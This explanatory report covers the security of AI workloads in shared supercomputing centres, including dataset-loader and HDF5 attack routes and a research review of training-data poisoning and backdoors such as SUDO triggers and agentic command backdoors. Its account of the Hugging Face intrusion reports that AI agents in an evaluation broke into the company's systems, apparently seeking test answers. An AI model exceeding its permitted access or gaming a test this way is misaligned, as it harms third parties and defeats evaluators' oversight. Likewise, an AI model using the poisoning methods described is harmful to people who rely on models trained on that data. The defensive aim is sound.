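# Securing AI workloads in shared high-performance computing centres, stage by stage

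## What AI work changes in a shared computing centre

High-performance computing (HPC) uses many computers, joined by a fast network, to work on a problem too large for one of them. Much of it happens in shared computing centres run by universities, national laboratories and public agencies, where hundreds or thousands of people use the same supercomputers for unrelated projects. For decades, the typical job was a scientific simulation, such as a model of the weather or a protein. Now people also use these machines to download datasets from the web, train artificial intelligence (AI) models, adapt models that came from elsewhere, and run the resulting models to answer requests.

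Public money is speeding this up. *AI Factories* (Garcia Lopez, Barcelona Pons and colleagues, 2025) puts the European Commission's investment at €1.5 billion for 13 AI centres, most of them extensions of existing supercomputers. The Swiss national supercomputing centre, CSCS, runs Alps, a machine with 10,752 accelerators, the processors (usually GPUs) that do the arithmetic of AI models. Alps serves a large national AI initiative alongside a broad range of other sciences (Schuppli, Mujkanovic and colleagues, 2025, *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX*).

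### One job, from login to result

*High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-223, divides a centre into four zones: access, management, computing and data storage. A single job passes through all of them.

A researcher who wants to train a model starts with an account at the centre, a username with membership in one or more project groups. She connects over the internet to a login node, a machine where users edit files, install software and submit jobs. Login nodes belong to the access zone, the only zone with a direct connection to outside networks. Other people use the same login node at the same time, and they may be able to see the commands she runs and use any network port she opens there. She moves large files through separate data transfer nodes, which often have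 no ordinary firewall because it would slow transfers down.

To run her program on the big machine, she writes a job script, a short text file that specifies how many compute nodes she wants and what to run on them. In a few lines, an example from Schuppli and colleagues requests 64 nodes with four tasks on each, then starts a Python training program inside a container, a packaged software environment that runs on the host's own operating-system kernel. She submits the script to the scheduler, often a program called Slurm, which queues everyone's jobs and assigns them nodes for a limited time. The scheduler runs in the management zone, together with the services that handle identities, configuration and logs. Ordinary users never log in there, but the scheduler acts on behalf of all of them. It therefore runs with high privileges, which an attacker would gain by taking it over.

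Her job may wait for minutes or days before the scheduler starts it in the computing zone under her account. Then 256 copies of her program begin exchanging numbers over the interconnect, a high-speed network that lets one machine read or write another's memory directly. These transfers may bypass the operating-system kernel and its protections.

All the copies read training data from the parallel filesystem and save their progress there. This fast storage, which every node shares, is the data storage zone. The filesystem itself usually does little to check who is requesting data and relies on the operating system on each node to do so. Guo and colleagues point out that a rogue machine that manages to mount the filesystem therefore controls all the data on it. Centres often keep no backup of user data, and some delete old files automatically, so she copies her results somewhere safer when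 the job ends. The nodes then go to the next person in the queue. Unless the centre cleans them first, traces of her data may remain in their memory and accelerators.

### What the design takes for granted

All this assumes that users are vetted and understand the code they run, and that a program may therefore do whatever its user's account may do. People seldom write this assumption down.

Every file has an owner, a group and a set of permissions. When a program tries to open a file, the kernel checks those permissions against the account running the program. It doesn't check who wrote the program or whether the user knows what is in it. A library that a researcher downloaded ten minutes ago can therefore open her code, her project's shared data and the login keys in her home directory, and it can submit jobs in her name. Guo and colleagues write that file permissions and the operating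 system's enforcement of them are often the only boundaries between users. They add that, depending on configuration, an administrator on one compute node may have administrator powers on every system in the centre.

Garcia Lopez and colleagues describe supercomputers as machines designed for experts in parallel programming, who get direct access to the hardware. They find that supercomputers offer less isolation than commercial clouds and less multi-tenancy, the ability to keep many customers apart on the same equipment. This trade-off was defensible because isolation tends to slow computation, and scientists may value security only as long as it does not slow their research. CSCS could also rely on its users to have goals generally close to its own.

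Still, the assumption was never quite true, because scientists have long run code that nobody in their group has read. Guo and colleagues count seven dependencies (libraries that a program needs to run) for HDF5, a library for storing scientific data, and 150 for rminer, a data-mining package. Before AI work arrived, many people in genomics, climate science and physics were already using supercomputers through Python toolkits without being experts in parallel programming. AI has made this existing weakness much more serious.

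### Why CSCS sees its machine-learning users differently

Schuppli and colleagues, most of whom work at CSCS, think the machine learning community differs from those they usually serve, though they say the security problems of machine learning are neither unique to it nor entirely new.

Machine learning attracts so much public and commercial interest that any incident has higher stakes. The size and speed of the machine learning community also add to the risk. Its shared code is an attractive target because it ends up on powerful, well-connected computers. CSCS names malicious code inside model files and packages that an attacker has set up for an installer to fetch by mistake as two ways in.

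CSCS has also seen attempts to run a captcha cracker on its machines. Such a program solves the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The paper mentions the attempts in one sentence and does not report who was behind them or whether any succeeded, so it shows little beyond the fact that somebody tried. Solving captchas is often an image-recognition task, so a job that does it would probably look much like the ordinary machine learning around it, whereas it might have stood out on a cluster full of fluid dynamics jobs. The case also undermines the assumption about vetted users, because the danger comes from someone with a working account who wants the computing power for something else, rather than from a harmful library that an honest user runs.

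Many of the new users have never used a job queue, and CSCS finds that improper use of the machine can harm everyone else on it. They also want things that a scheduler was not designed to provide, such as a program that tracks experiments and runs continuously for the life of a project. If the centre offers no proper place to run such a service, users may reserve expensive compute nodes and improvise one. Defenders then have to deal with a listening port that nobody at the centre set up or maintains.

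Finally, CSCS finds it harder to stay neutral. It prefers to leave ethical questions about research to other institutions and to peer review, but it cannot do so when the infrastructure is at risk. For example, bulk downloading from websites can get the centre's internet addresses blacklisted for everybody, which is why CSCS forbids web crawling on Alps. All of this is one centre's experience, reported without incident counts, so it is a better guide to the kinds of problems to expect than to how often they occur.

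### How AI computing differs from simulation

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which NIST published in July 2026 as draft SP 800-239, compares conventional HPC systems with data centres built for AI more systematically, zone by zone. Not all of it applies to a scientific centre where AI is one workload among many, because it focuses on purpose-built AI data centres.

Most of the hardware differences serve to increase speed. AI data centres pack in more accelerators, use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers where scientific computing favours 32 or 64 bits, and place very fast memory beside the processor. Little of this changes who can attack whom, although dense and expensive accelerators give operators a reason to split them among several customers.

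AI work makes storage and software more important. A simulation typically starts from inputs that its own scientists prepared. AI training uses video, audio, documents and web text in whatever format they arrive, and developers often start from models and datasets published by third parties because making their own would cost too much. Outside data can also keep arriving after training. In retrieval-augmented generation, for instance, a system looks up documents when it answers a question and gives them to the model with the question.

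The largest change is in the access zone. In a conventional centre, this zone mainly lets users log in to work on the machine and move their files. In an AI data centre, it also houses a gateway that receives requests from outside applications, passes them to whichever server is running the model, and returns the answers. People without an account at the centre can therefore send text that a program inside it must process. Monitoring in the management zone then has to cover more than logins and job records, including the wording of requests.

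A simulation also runs as a batch job, which holds a fixed set of nodes for hours or days and then releases them. A model in service has to answer requests within seconds, at any hour and in any volume. Garcia Lopez and colleagues see three ways for a supercomputing centre to accommodate this. It can put a thin web page in front of the existing scheduler, which supports such services badly. It can buy separate hardware and run a cloud-style system there, though its administrators may then have to defend public services for the first time. Or it can run both systems and move idle accelerators between them. The researchers favour this third option because idle accelerators waste money, but they list the isolation of computing resources among the problems it leaves to solve. That problem is important because a node that serves the public in the morning and runs a private research job in the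 afternoon has to be clean each time it switches between the two.

### Who gets hurt, and at which stage

An attack can harm the centre's machines, administrator accounts, computing hours, internet addresses and reputation. It can also harm users who have no part in the compromised job, when an intruder reads or deletes their files or when their own work slows down or crashes. It can harm the model or its results too, even while every machine is working normally. An attacker may copy the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, or may poison the training data by planting examples that make the finished model misbehave, which can affect people outside the centre.

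It is useful to distinguish these three kinds of damage because a control against one often does nothing about another. File permissions, for example, keep one project out of another's directories but don't protect against a poisoned dataset that a user downloaded legitimately. A single malicious library, however, could do all three kinds of damage within hours.

Each party's exposure depends on the stage of the work. Schuppli and colleagues divide a machine-learning project into gathering data, preparing it, training, inference (running the finished model) and sharing. For security, it makes sense to combine gathering and preparation into one stage, ingestion, and to split training into training from scratch and fine-tuning (further training an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset).

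| Stage | What enters from outside | What code runs | What stays listening | Who can be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Web pages, images, public datasets, lists of links | Download scripts, unpacking tools, format readers, code supplied with a dataset | Usually nothing beyond the centre's own transfer nodes | The user and project, through whatever the account can reach; the centre, if outside services block its addresses; later, people who rely on a poisoned model |
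| Training | Libraries, containers, prepared data | The training program and its dependencies, on many nodes for days or weeks | Connections among the job's own processes; experiment trackers; debugging ports | Other users of the same nodes, network and storage; the model, through altered data or saved copies |
| Fine-tuning | Someone else's model, sometimes with code; a small and often sensitive dataset | Model-loading code, then much the same software as in training | Much the same as in training, often with interactive sessions | People whose details are in the data; the project; users of the adapted model |
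| Inference | Requests, retrieved documents, model files | The inference server; for AI agents, also commands that the model writes | The server and its gateway, for as long as the service runs | People who send requests; the owner of the weights; the centre, if an attacker gets through the service |

Each stage passes its files to the next, so a problem introduced at one stage can reach later ones. A poisoned example added during ingestion may have no visible effect until somebody queries the finished model, perhaps months later at another site. The volume of data makes such problems hard to catch along the way. Data gathering tends to produce many small files in assorted formats, and the checkpoints saved during a large training run can amount to terabytes across thousands of files. Guo and colleagues note that malware scanners, mostly designed for single machines, are too slow for storage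 on this scale and can slow down running jobs.

A training job can also have a listening port, which makes it reachable over the network well before anyone thinks of the project as running a service. At CSCS, for example, a user can add a few lines of configuration to open a remote-login port into a container and debug a training program from an ordinary code editor.

### Users, model owners and operators

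In a simulation centre the main relationship is between the users and the operator. AI often adds a third party, the owner of the model. Guo and Tomlinson, borrowing from a white paper by the chip maker NVIDIA, call the result a three-way "Trust Dilemma". Users need their data and applications to stay private, model owners need to protect their weights and algorithms, and operators need to protect the machines from malicious code and attacks by their own tenants.

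Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a company's model on patient records at a national centre. The hospital doesn't want the centre's administrators or the company to see the records. The company doesn't want a hospital employee to take its weights. The centre can't be sure that the model files or the hospital's scripts are harmless.

This is hard because a measure that protects one party can put another at risk. Encryption with a key that only the user holds keeps even system administrators out of the data, and presumably also keeps them from scanning it for malware. Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging every request and answer to help catch someone who is copying a model by questioning it at length, but the log then holds whatever the users asked. Part of their answer is confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted and isolated while working on it, so that neither the operator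 nor intruders can reach it. This resolves much of the trust problem between the hospital and the centre's administrators, but it does not show the centre whether the code inside is safe to run.

Open science often simplifies the relationship between the centre, the user and the model's owner. If the weights are already public, the owner doesn't need the centre to keep them secret. The owner is also unlikely to be available to vouch for the particular copy a user downloaded, so the centre has to deal with files from an unknown source.

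The law firm Wiley observes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that NIST's draft treats security as a shared responsibility but puts more emphasis on operators. A commercial provider can hire staff for these security duties, but publicly funded centres such as CSCS have tighter resources and would have to take on the duties alongside the simulation work they already support.

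### What NIST offers so far

SP 800-223, the source of the four zones, is a conceptual guide. The requirements are in SP 800-234, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in final form on 4 May 2026. The overlay starts from NIST's general catalogue of security controls and its "moderate" baseline, the middle of three standard selections from that catalogue. It tailors 60 controls to HPC, adding guidance or discussion where the general wording fits a supercomputer badly. Several members of the team work at national laboratories and university computing centres, and they wrote for the security managers, compliance officers, system administrators and agency programme managers who have to apply the overlay. Organisations can adapt it to their own needs. It counts AI training among the uses of HPC but covers HPC systems in general.

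SP 800-239 addresses AI specifically, but it is still a draft. NIST's publication record lists only the version of 27 July 2026. Comments closed on 25 September, and no later version appears to have come out by early December. The draft analyses threats and suggests remedies in broad terms, as groundwork for guidelines that NIST has yet to write. A shared centre that needs controls today would do best to use those in the overlay, and to consult the draft for what the overlay may not cover, starting with requests from people who have no account.

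## Receiving datasets without running an attacker's code

Before a model trains on a dataset, ordinary programs download it, unpack it and convert it into a format that training code can read quickly. These programs run with the permissions of whoever started them, and an attacker can exploit them through a file's structure even if every example in the file is harmless. The next section covers harmful examples in well-formed files.

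### How a dataset attacks its reader

An attacker's most direct way to get code run through a dataset is a loader script, a Python program that comes with the dataset and prepares its contents for use. Anyone who loads the dataset runs the script. Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large public collection of models and datasets, supported such scripts for years in its `datasets` library. According to a reply in *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, an undated thread on the company's forum, Hugging Face had to switch off the preview page for datasets with scripts because people were abusing it.

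Version 4.0.0 of the library dropped loader scripts. This closed the route for attackers but broke datasets that people were using, including GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. When a user reported the failure (NelsonGc, in *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError*), the reply was that nobody had yet had time to convert it. In the forum thread *Cannot load Conll2003*, users of another dataset were advised to load a copy that somebody else had converted or go back to version 3.6.0 or earlier. Going back restores the risk, so upgrading a centre's shared installation doesn't protect a user who keeps an old version in her own directory.

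A configuration file can run code less visibly. Some data loaders accept templates in it, which are text with placeholders that the program fills in, such as a file name with the year left blank. Jinja2, a common Python template engine, evaluates any expression in a placeholder, and an expression can be a small program. Jinja2 has a sandbox, a restricted mode for untrusted templates, but it is not enough by itself. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1472* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a bug that let an attacker run arbitrary Python despite the sandbox. The attacker needed control of both the template's content and its file name, which a dataset's author may well have. Loaders are safer if they substitute plain text without evaluating expressions.

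Array files can also carry code, although they normally hold only numbers. NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays, can store arbitrary Python objects in them using Python's pickle format, which can run code when a program loads it. NumPy has blocked loading such objects by default since 2019, but a user can override the block with one argument. If a dataset's instructions call for this override, the centre should treat its files like loader scripts.

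Archives can do damage even if nothing in them is run. If an unpacking tool doesn't check the file names in an archive, a name that leads out of the destination folder can make it overwrite a file elsewhere. Symbolic links, which redirect one path to another, can have the same effect. OSV's *CVE-2026-65010* (2026) describes a version of this problem in the `datasets` library in which the archive can be harmless. An attacker on the same machine guesses where the library will unpack a file and puts a link there first. The library then follows the link and overwrites its target. The entry rates the flaw as medium severity (4.4 out of 10) and says the attacker needs local access. Every user on a login node has local access, and research groups often share one download folder to save space, so the score probably understates the danger in a shared centre.

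Other flaws leak files. A dataset stored as a folder of images often includes a table that gives the file name for each example. The same library, up to version 5.0.0, did not check those names properly, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-66007* (2026). A name could therefore point to a private file elsewhere on the user's disk, and the library would copy that file into the dataset it saved or uploaded, where the user might publish it.

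The scientific data format HDF5 allows something similar by design. With a feature called external raw storage, an HDF5 file can describe an array's shape and number type but leave the numbers in another file, whose path it records. When a program reads the array, the HDF5 library opens the other file with the program's permissions and returns its bytes as the array's contents, even if that file is a private login key. The HDF5 file is valid and contains no code, so a malware scanner would probably not flag it.

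### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation used two of these routes to break into Hugging Face, apparently to find the solutions to the evaluation's test problems. Hugging Face automatically processes uploaded datasets and serves the results through its website and programming interface.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described two ways of executing code, through a dataset loader that ran remote code and through a template injection. Hugging Face's longer *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) corrected this on 27 July. According to the summary reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the first flaw was an HDF5 read that returned local files, and only the second, the template injection, ran code. A centre that guards only against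 code execution would therefore miss the first step.

According to the security company Elastic, the agents first tried to make the loader fetch data from the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address where a cloud machine can look up its own credentials. The loader had a list of permitted web addresses, and the attempt failed. But the list covered only remote addresses, not local paths, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. So the agents then uploaded HDF5 files whose arrays pointed to files on the processing machine.

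One of those was `/proc/self/environ`, a Linux file that lists the running program's environment variables. These are named settings a program receives when it starts, often including passwords and access tokens. Hugging Face's service read the file as if it were data and returned the contents. The agents also got the source code of the worker, the program processing the datasets, which presumably helped them find their next move. They then put a template in a dataset's configuration, and the worker executed it.

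Once they could run code there, the loader's list of permitted addresses no longer applied. From inside the worker, they could reach the metadata service, which gave them the node's credentials. They used these to obtain further tokens, then started a container with the node's own disk mounted in it, which gave them full control of the node. Late on 11 July they used a stolen credential for a shared service account that somebody had mistakenly given administrator rights, which gave them access to several internal clusters at once. noze's summary also lists a key to the company's private network, through which the agents reached 181 devices, and credentials with write access to the company's source code.

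Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner*, a second vendor's account, covers much the same chain and notes that every technique in it is old. noze concludes that the chain broke on identities, not code. That fairly explains how far the intruders got, but a worker with no secrets in its environment and no route to the metadata service would have given them much less to start with.

The agents took little compared with what they could reach. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions between 9 and 13 July, including those outside its own systems. It found that they had read records of search queries and accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test problems. It found no tampering with public models or datasets, and no unauthorised changes to its code. These findings come from Hugging Face's own investigation, and noze noted at the time that no outside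 investigator had confirmed them.

Afterwards Hugging Face closed both loader paths, rebuilt the compromised nodes, replaced the affected credentials and tightened the rules on what its clusters would run. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. noze reports that Hugging Face's containers can no longer reach the metadata service.

A supercomputing centre seldom processes files from strangers automatically, so an attacker usually has to get a user to pick up the dataset. The attacker also needs a way to retrieve the stolen bytes, which Hugging Face's interface provided and a private conversion job may not. However, a conversion program that runs under a researcher's account has all of her access, which is more than many cloud workers have.

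### A feature that worked as designed

The HDF Group, which maintains HDF5, objects to calling this an HDF5 vulnerability. Its executive director, Gerd Heber (2026), writes that external storage behaved as documented and that Hugging Face fixed the problem in its own software, without an update to the HDF5 library. External storage has been part of HDF5 since version 1.0.0, released in November 1998, according to the HDF Group's *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability*.

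The group calls the incident a "confused deputy" problem. The HDF5 library runs with the permissions of the program that calls it. An outsider who couldn't read the worker's files supplied an HDF5 file that pointed to them. The worker, which had permission to read them, did so and returned the result to the outsider. Every access check worked correctly, because each one tested only whether the worker had permission.

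The HDF Group has an obvious interest in this account, but it is right that the problem has to be fixed in each program that opens files from outside. There is no corrected version of HDF5 for an administrator to install, and a scan for outdated software will not find the problem. Vulners' *CVE-2026-1669* reports that in versions 3.0.0 to 3.13.1 of Keras, a library for building neural networks, a crafted model file could use the same external references to read local files. That entry, too, lists the application rather than HDF5 as the affected product.

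This is awkward for scientific centres because HDF5 is one of their standard formats, and many simulation codes, plotting tools and conversion scripts use the library. These programs were mostly written for files that colleagues had produced. Suppose a centre runs a web service that plots users' HDF5 files and has permission to read every project's directory. A user could submit a file that points to another project's data, and the service would plot that data. The file permissions that normally separate the two projects would not prevent this.

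Heber accepts that "working as designed" is not a sufficient answer, since a feature meant for trusted colleagues now runs in services that take files from anyone. The HDF Group plans an "untrusted-file profile", in which the library would refuse by default to open anything outside the file, but it has not settled the details. The group's *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* asks people who run such services which of these features their work needs. Until the profile exists, each centre has to write its own checks.

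### Links that now lead to malware

Some datasets arrive as a list of web addresses, and users have to download the contents themselves. Schuppli and colleagues explain that hosting data carries more legal liability than hosting references to it, and that a host also needs ways to find and remove problematic material. Publishers therefore share the list instead, but some of its links stop working over time.

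The paper's example is COYO, a common dataset of images with captions. Many of its images have disappeared, and some of their addresses now serve malware. The paper gives no count. A program that expects a photograph will probably fail on most of these files, although a malformed image could exploit a flaw in the image decoder. CSCS instead highlights the risk that the automatic protection services run by large content delivery networks may restrict or block an IP address that downloads from infected links.

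Crawling, in which a program follows links to collect pages in bulk, carries the same risk of being blocked. Website owners who resent AI crawlers have also built traps such as Nepenthes and iocaine to slow them down, and a crawler running on a compute node would waste an expensive allocation if it got stuck in one.

Users of Alps have internet access, but the ban on crawling means they may not download in bulk from websites that have not agreed to the load. A firewall monitors outbound traffic, including its volume, and CSCS can block a source while it investigates. CSCS systems outside Alps have slightly looser rules. Traffic volume doesn't reveal what is being downloaded, however, so a modest download from a list of bad links could stay under any threshold. A researcher working through such a list may not think of it as crawling, though the traffic would look almost the same to the websites.

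### An intake procedure

A centre can deal with most of these routes by putting each outside dataset through five steps before anyone trains on it. CSCS and the HDF Group recommend parts of this process, but neither reports how much overhead those parts add.

1. **Download through a transfer node.** A plain download tool saves the files exactly as they arrive, without unpacking or opening them. It should fetch a named version of the dataset, so that a later change by the publisher can't slip in unnoticed. Lists of links are better fetched from a separate machine whose internet address the centre can afford to have blocked, or replaced with a hosted copy if the publisher will supply one. The main cost is convenience. Researchers are used to one command that downloads a dataset and loads it, and this splits the command in two and adds a wait.

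2. **Convert in a job without network or credentials.** The job turns the files into a plain format such as Parquet, which stores tables. It runs in a container that can see only the input folder and an empty output folder, under an account that belongs to no research project. The separate account matters because a job under the researcher's own account could still read her files if it got out of the container. Her environment variables need attention too, since Slurm normally copies them from the login session into a batch job, tokens included. Cutting off the network need not cut off the parallel filesystem, because the host's kernel handles that connection. If the converter does contain a flaw, the attacker's code then finds little to steal and has no direct way to send it out. It could still attack the host's kernel.

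This is probably the most demanding step. Somebody has to maintain the account and the container, conversion uses computing time, and tools that download missing components from the internet will fail unless staff add those components in advance. The step also makes it possible to use datasets such as GAIA that depend on a loader script. Staff can read the script, run it once inside the job, and keep only its output.

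3. **Refuse external references.** Before the job reads any data, it lists every reference that leads outside the dataset and rejects the file if it finds one. For HDF5, the HDF Group recommends inspecting references without following them, and applying the same policy to three related features: external links, which lead to objects in other HDF5 files; virtual datasets, which assemble one array from pieces of several files; and plugins, which are compiled code that the library loads while reading. The check should also cover links and outward-leading names in archives, file names in metadata tables, and templates in configuration files.

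Some legitimate datasets will fail, because a large experiment may write thousands of files and use a virtual dataset to present them as one. The centre can allow references that stay within the dataset's own folder, as the HDF Group also suggests, or merge the files into one. Merging takes time and temporarily needs about twice the space. Either way, staff have to handle the exceptions.

4. **Record hashes.** A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, which changes if the file does. The centre records one for each file that arrived and one for each file the conversion produced, together with the source, the date and the version of the converter. If the publisher supplies hashes, comparing them will reveal a substituted file. The cost is one more pass over the data: at 2 gigabytes per second, 100 terabytes takes about 14 hours, though many nodes can share the work. A hash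 can't show that a file was safe in the first place. Its use comes later, when someone discovers that a dataset was malicious and the centre needs to know which projects have it.

5. **Publish read-only.** The finished dataset goes into a directory that users can read but only the intake account can change. Groups then have less reason to keep a shared, writable download folder, which is what the symbolic-link attack needs. CSCS already encourages users to pack static datasets into SquashFS, a compressed read-only format that holds a whole folder in one file, because reading many small files slows its storage down. Here the secure choice may also be the faster one. Staff should build the packed file themselves, since the kernel has to interpret it when a job opens it.

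This approach requires storage and upkeep. Every correction creates a new version, and running projects may need the old one for months. If the centre also keeps the original files, it has to store two copies of the data. For text, the second copy can be small. Schuppli and colleagues report that data already split into tokens, the units a language model reads, is usually 4 to 100 times smaller than the original, so storing it adds 1 to 25 per cent. But tokenised text works only for models that use the same tokens.

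Users can still skip this procedure. On a machine like Alps, where they have internet access, they can download a dataset into their own directories and open it with any version of a library. A centre could block that traffic, but doing so would break a lot of legitimate work. It may have more success making approved copies easier to use than fresh downloads, starting with the datasets that many groups want.

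## Keeping poisoned examples out of training data

The intake procedure protects machines from attacks embedded in the datasets they read, but it does not stop well-formed files that cause harm only when a model is trained on them.

Suppose an attacker wants a language model to write nonsense (the target behaviour) whenever a prompt contains the word SUDO in angle brackets (the trigger). She publishes some web pages that contain ordinary text, then the trigger, then random words. A language model learns by predicting what comes next, and the trigger appears almost nowhere else, so the model can learn little about it except that nonsense follows. Users who never type the trigger get normal answers.

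### What poisoning can do to a model

The SUDO example is a backdoor. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes backdoors from attacks that lower a model's overall performance, for instance by mislabelling training examples. An ordinary test will usually reveal this drop in performance, though perhaps only after a project has used its computing hours. The same test is likely to miss a backdoor, because the test questions don't contain the trigger.

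An attacker can also bias a model's answers without a trigger. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. A model trained on these examples may give a slanted answer to anyone who asks it to compare the two, and no single answer looks like a malfunction.

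### How outsiders get into a web-scale dataset

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an outsider with little money could do it.

One poisoning method exploits datasets that consist of web addresses and captions. When the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, anyone can take it over and serve a different picture at the old address, which the dataset still pairs with the original caption. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images.

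Far fewer images can be enough. The researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the data, choosing ones whose captions suited the attack and whose domains could be bought for $1,000 in total. In 60% of attempts, the trained model misclassified a picture that the researchers had picked in advance. They also bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. The logs showed more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs of earlier attacks of this kind and found none.

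The second method is to make a malicious edit to a Wikipedia article just before it is copied. Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and instead publishes complete copies, which it starts making on the 1st and 20th of each month. The copying programs go through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict, usually to within about half an hour, when a given article would be copied. The published copy would keep the malicious edit even if volunteers undid it on the live site within minutes. The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, and a median of 8.2% in the other languages they studied. They made no edits to test this, and they expected Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker below those figures.

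Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training corpus, so Graf and colleagues looked for a way to poison the corpus through other websites. They chose comment sections, which appeared on 3.4% of some 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most of the text in such corpora. In their own copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with poisoned ones and ran the pages through Dolma 3's processing steps. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments, and 5.5% of the pages that still held a poisoned comment then passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt to poison a random page gets a comment into the corpus.

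At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible for a program that posts automatically. By the same figures, an attacker who tried only pages with comment sections would need about 6,300. But Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, so they couldn't measure how many posts moderators and spam protection would stop.

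### The 250-document result

The target of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., October 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model normally received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They ran every configuration three times and trained 72 models in all, including some small ones that received half or double the usual amount of text.

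Each document poisoned with the SUDO backdoor opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The team compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and they counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%.

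The researchers also continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, using a trigger that made it switch from English to German. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. These runs used Baskerville, a shared academic supercomputer at the University of Birmingham.

Anthropic limits the finding to simple, low-stakes backdoors, and writing nonsense is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant. The study trained no model larger than 13 billion parameters and did not try to plant backdoors that steal data or take actions. It also left out realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. A rough imitation of those stages almost eliminated the German backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) is therefore right to caution that the result does not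 prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model to leak data.

### Why a fixed number is worse than a fixed share

Earlier studies usually stated the amount of poison as a share of the training data. On the 600-million-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.0035% of the tokens. If an attacker always needed that share, poisoning the 13-billion-parameter model would have taken about 5,400 documents, and poisoning a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would take more than 200,000. Nobody has shown that 250 would be enough at that scale, but the number needed did not rise over the range Souly and colleagues tested.

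When an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, a larger crawl helps the attacker, because it takes in more pages that she could have poisoned and she needs no more poison than before. Collecting more clean data would be a defence if the attack instead needed a fixed share of the training data, since she would have to add more poison as the dataset grew.

Filtering also gets harder as more poisoned documents reach the filter. Suppose that 100 poisoned documents are harmless and 250 are enough for an attack. If 250 reach the filter, it has to catch 60% of them to let through no more than 100. If 2,500 reach it, it has to catch 96%, and if 25,000 reach it, 99.6%. A stricter filter also throws away more clean data. In a corpus of 100 million documents, a filter that wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand throws away 100,000 of them.

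### What the 2026 studies add

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents that type commands into a terminal. The most effective poison was a claim that a certain kind of file path calls for downloading and running a script from a particular web address, placed in what looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a software fix.

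The trigger was any path containing the word "anthropic", so a user at the targeted company could set it off by accident. When the poisoned examples made up 0.1% of the corpus, the largest model produced the malicious command for 92.7% of requests that mentioned such a path. A request counted if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

That result took about half a million documents. With 2,500 documents and a rare string as the trigger, the command appeared for only 1.4% of requests in a single training run, compared with 20% for the same trigger with the full half million. These documents were short, so 2,500 of them contained about as much text as the 250 in the earlier study. Training a model to run a command thus seems to take considerably more poisoned data than training it to write nonsense, although the two experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison.

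The studies disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable after post-training. Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as models grew from 0.6 to 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues, whose models ranged from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, found the reverse for biased answers. Clean instruction tuning left the smallest model with about 40% of the bias and the two largest with less than 15%.

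The two studies also disagree about whether clean training removes a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, deactivated a backdoor planted at an earlier stage. Hu and colleagues used preference data from the same public collection, but their backdoor survived almost unchanged.

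The most likely explanation is that clean training removes a backdoor when it happens to cover the hidden behaviour. The preference data teaches models to handle harmful requests, the behaviour the first backdoor affected, but presumably contains little about terminal commands. The imitation post-training that nearly eliminated the German backdoor consisted of German questions with English answers, so it also covered the hidden behaviour directly. A centre that doesn't know what an attacker planted can't rely on later training to remove it.

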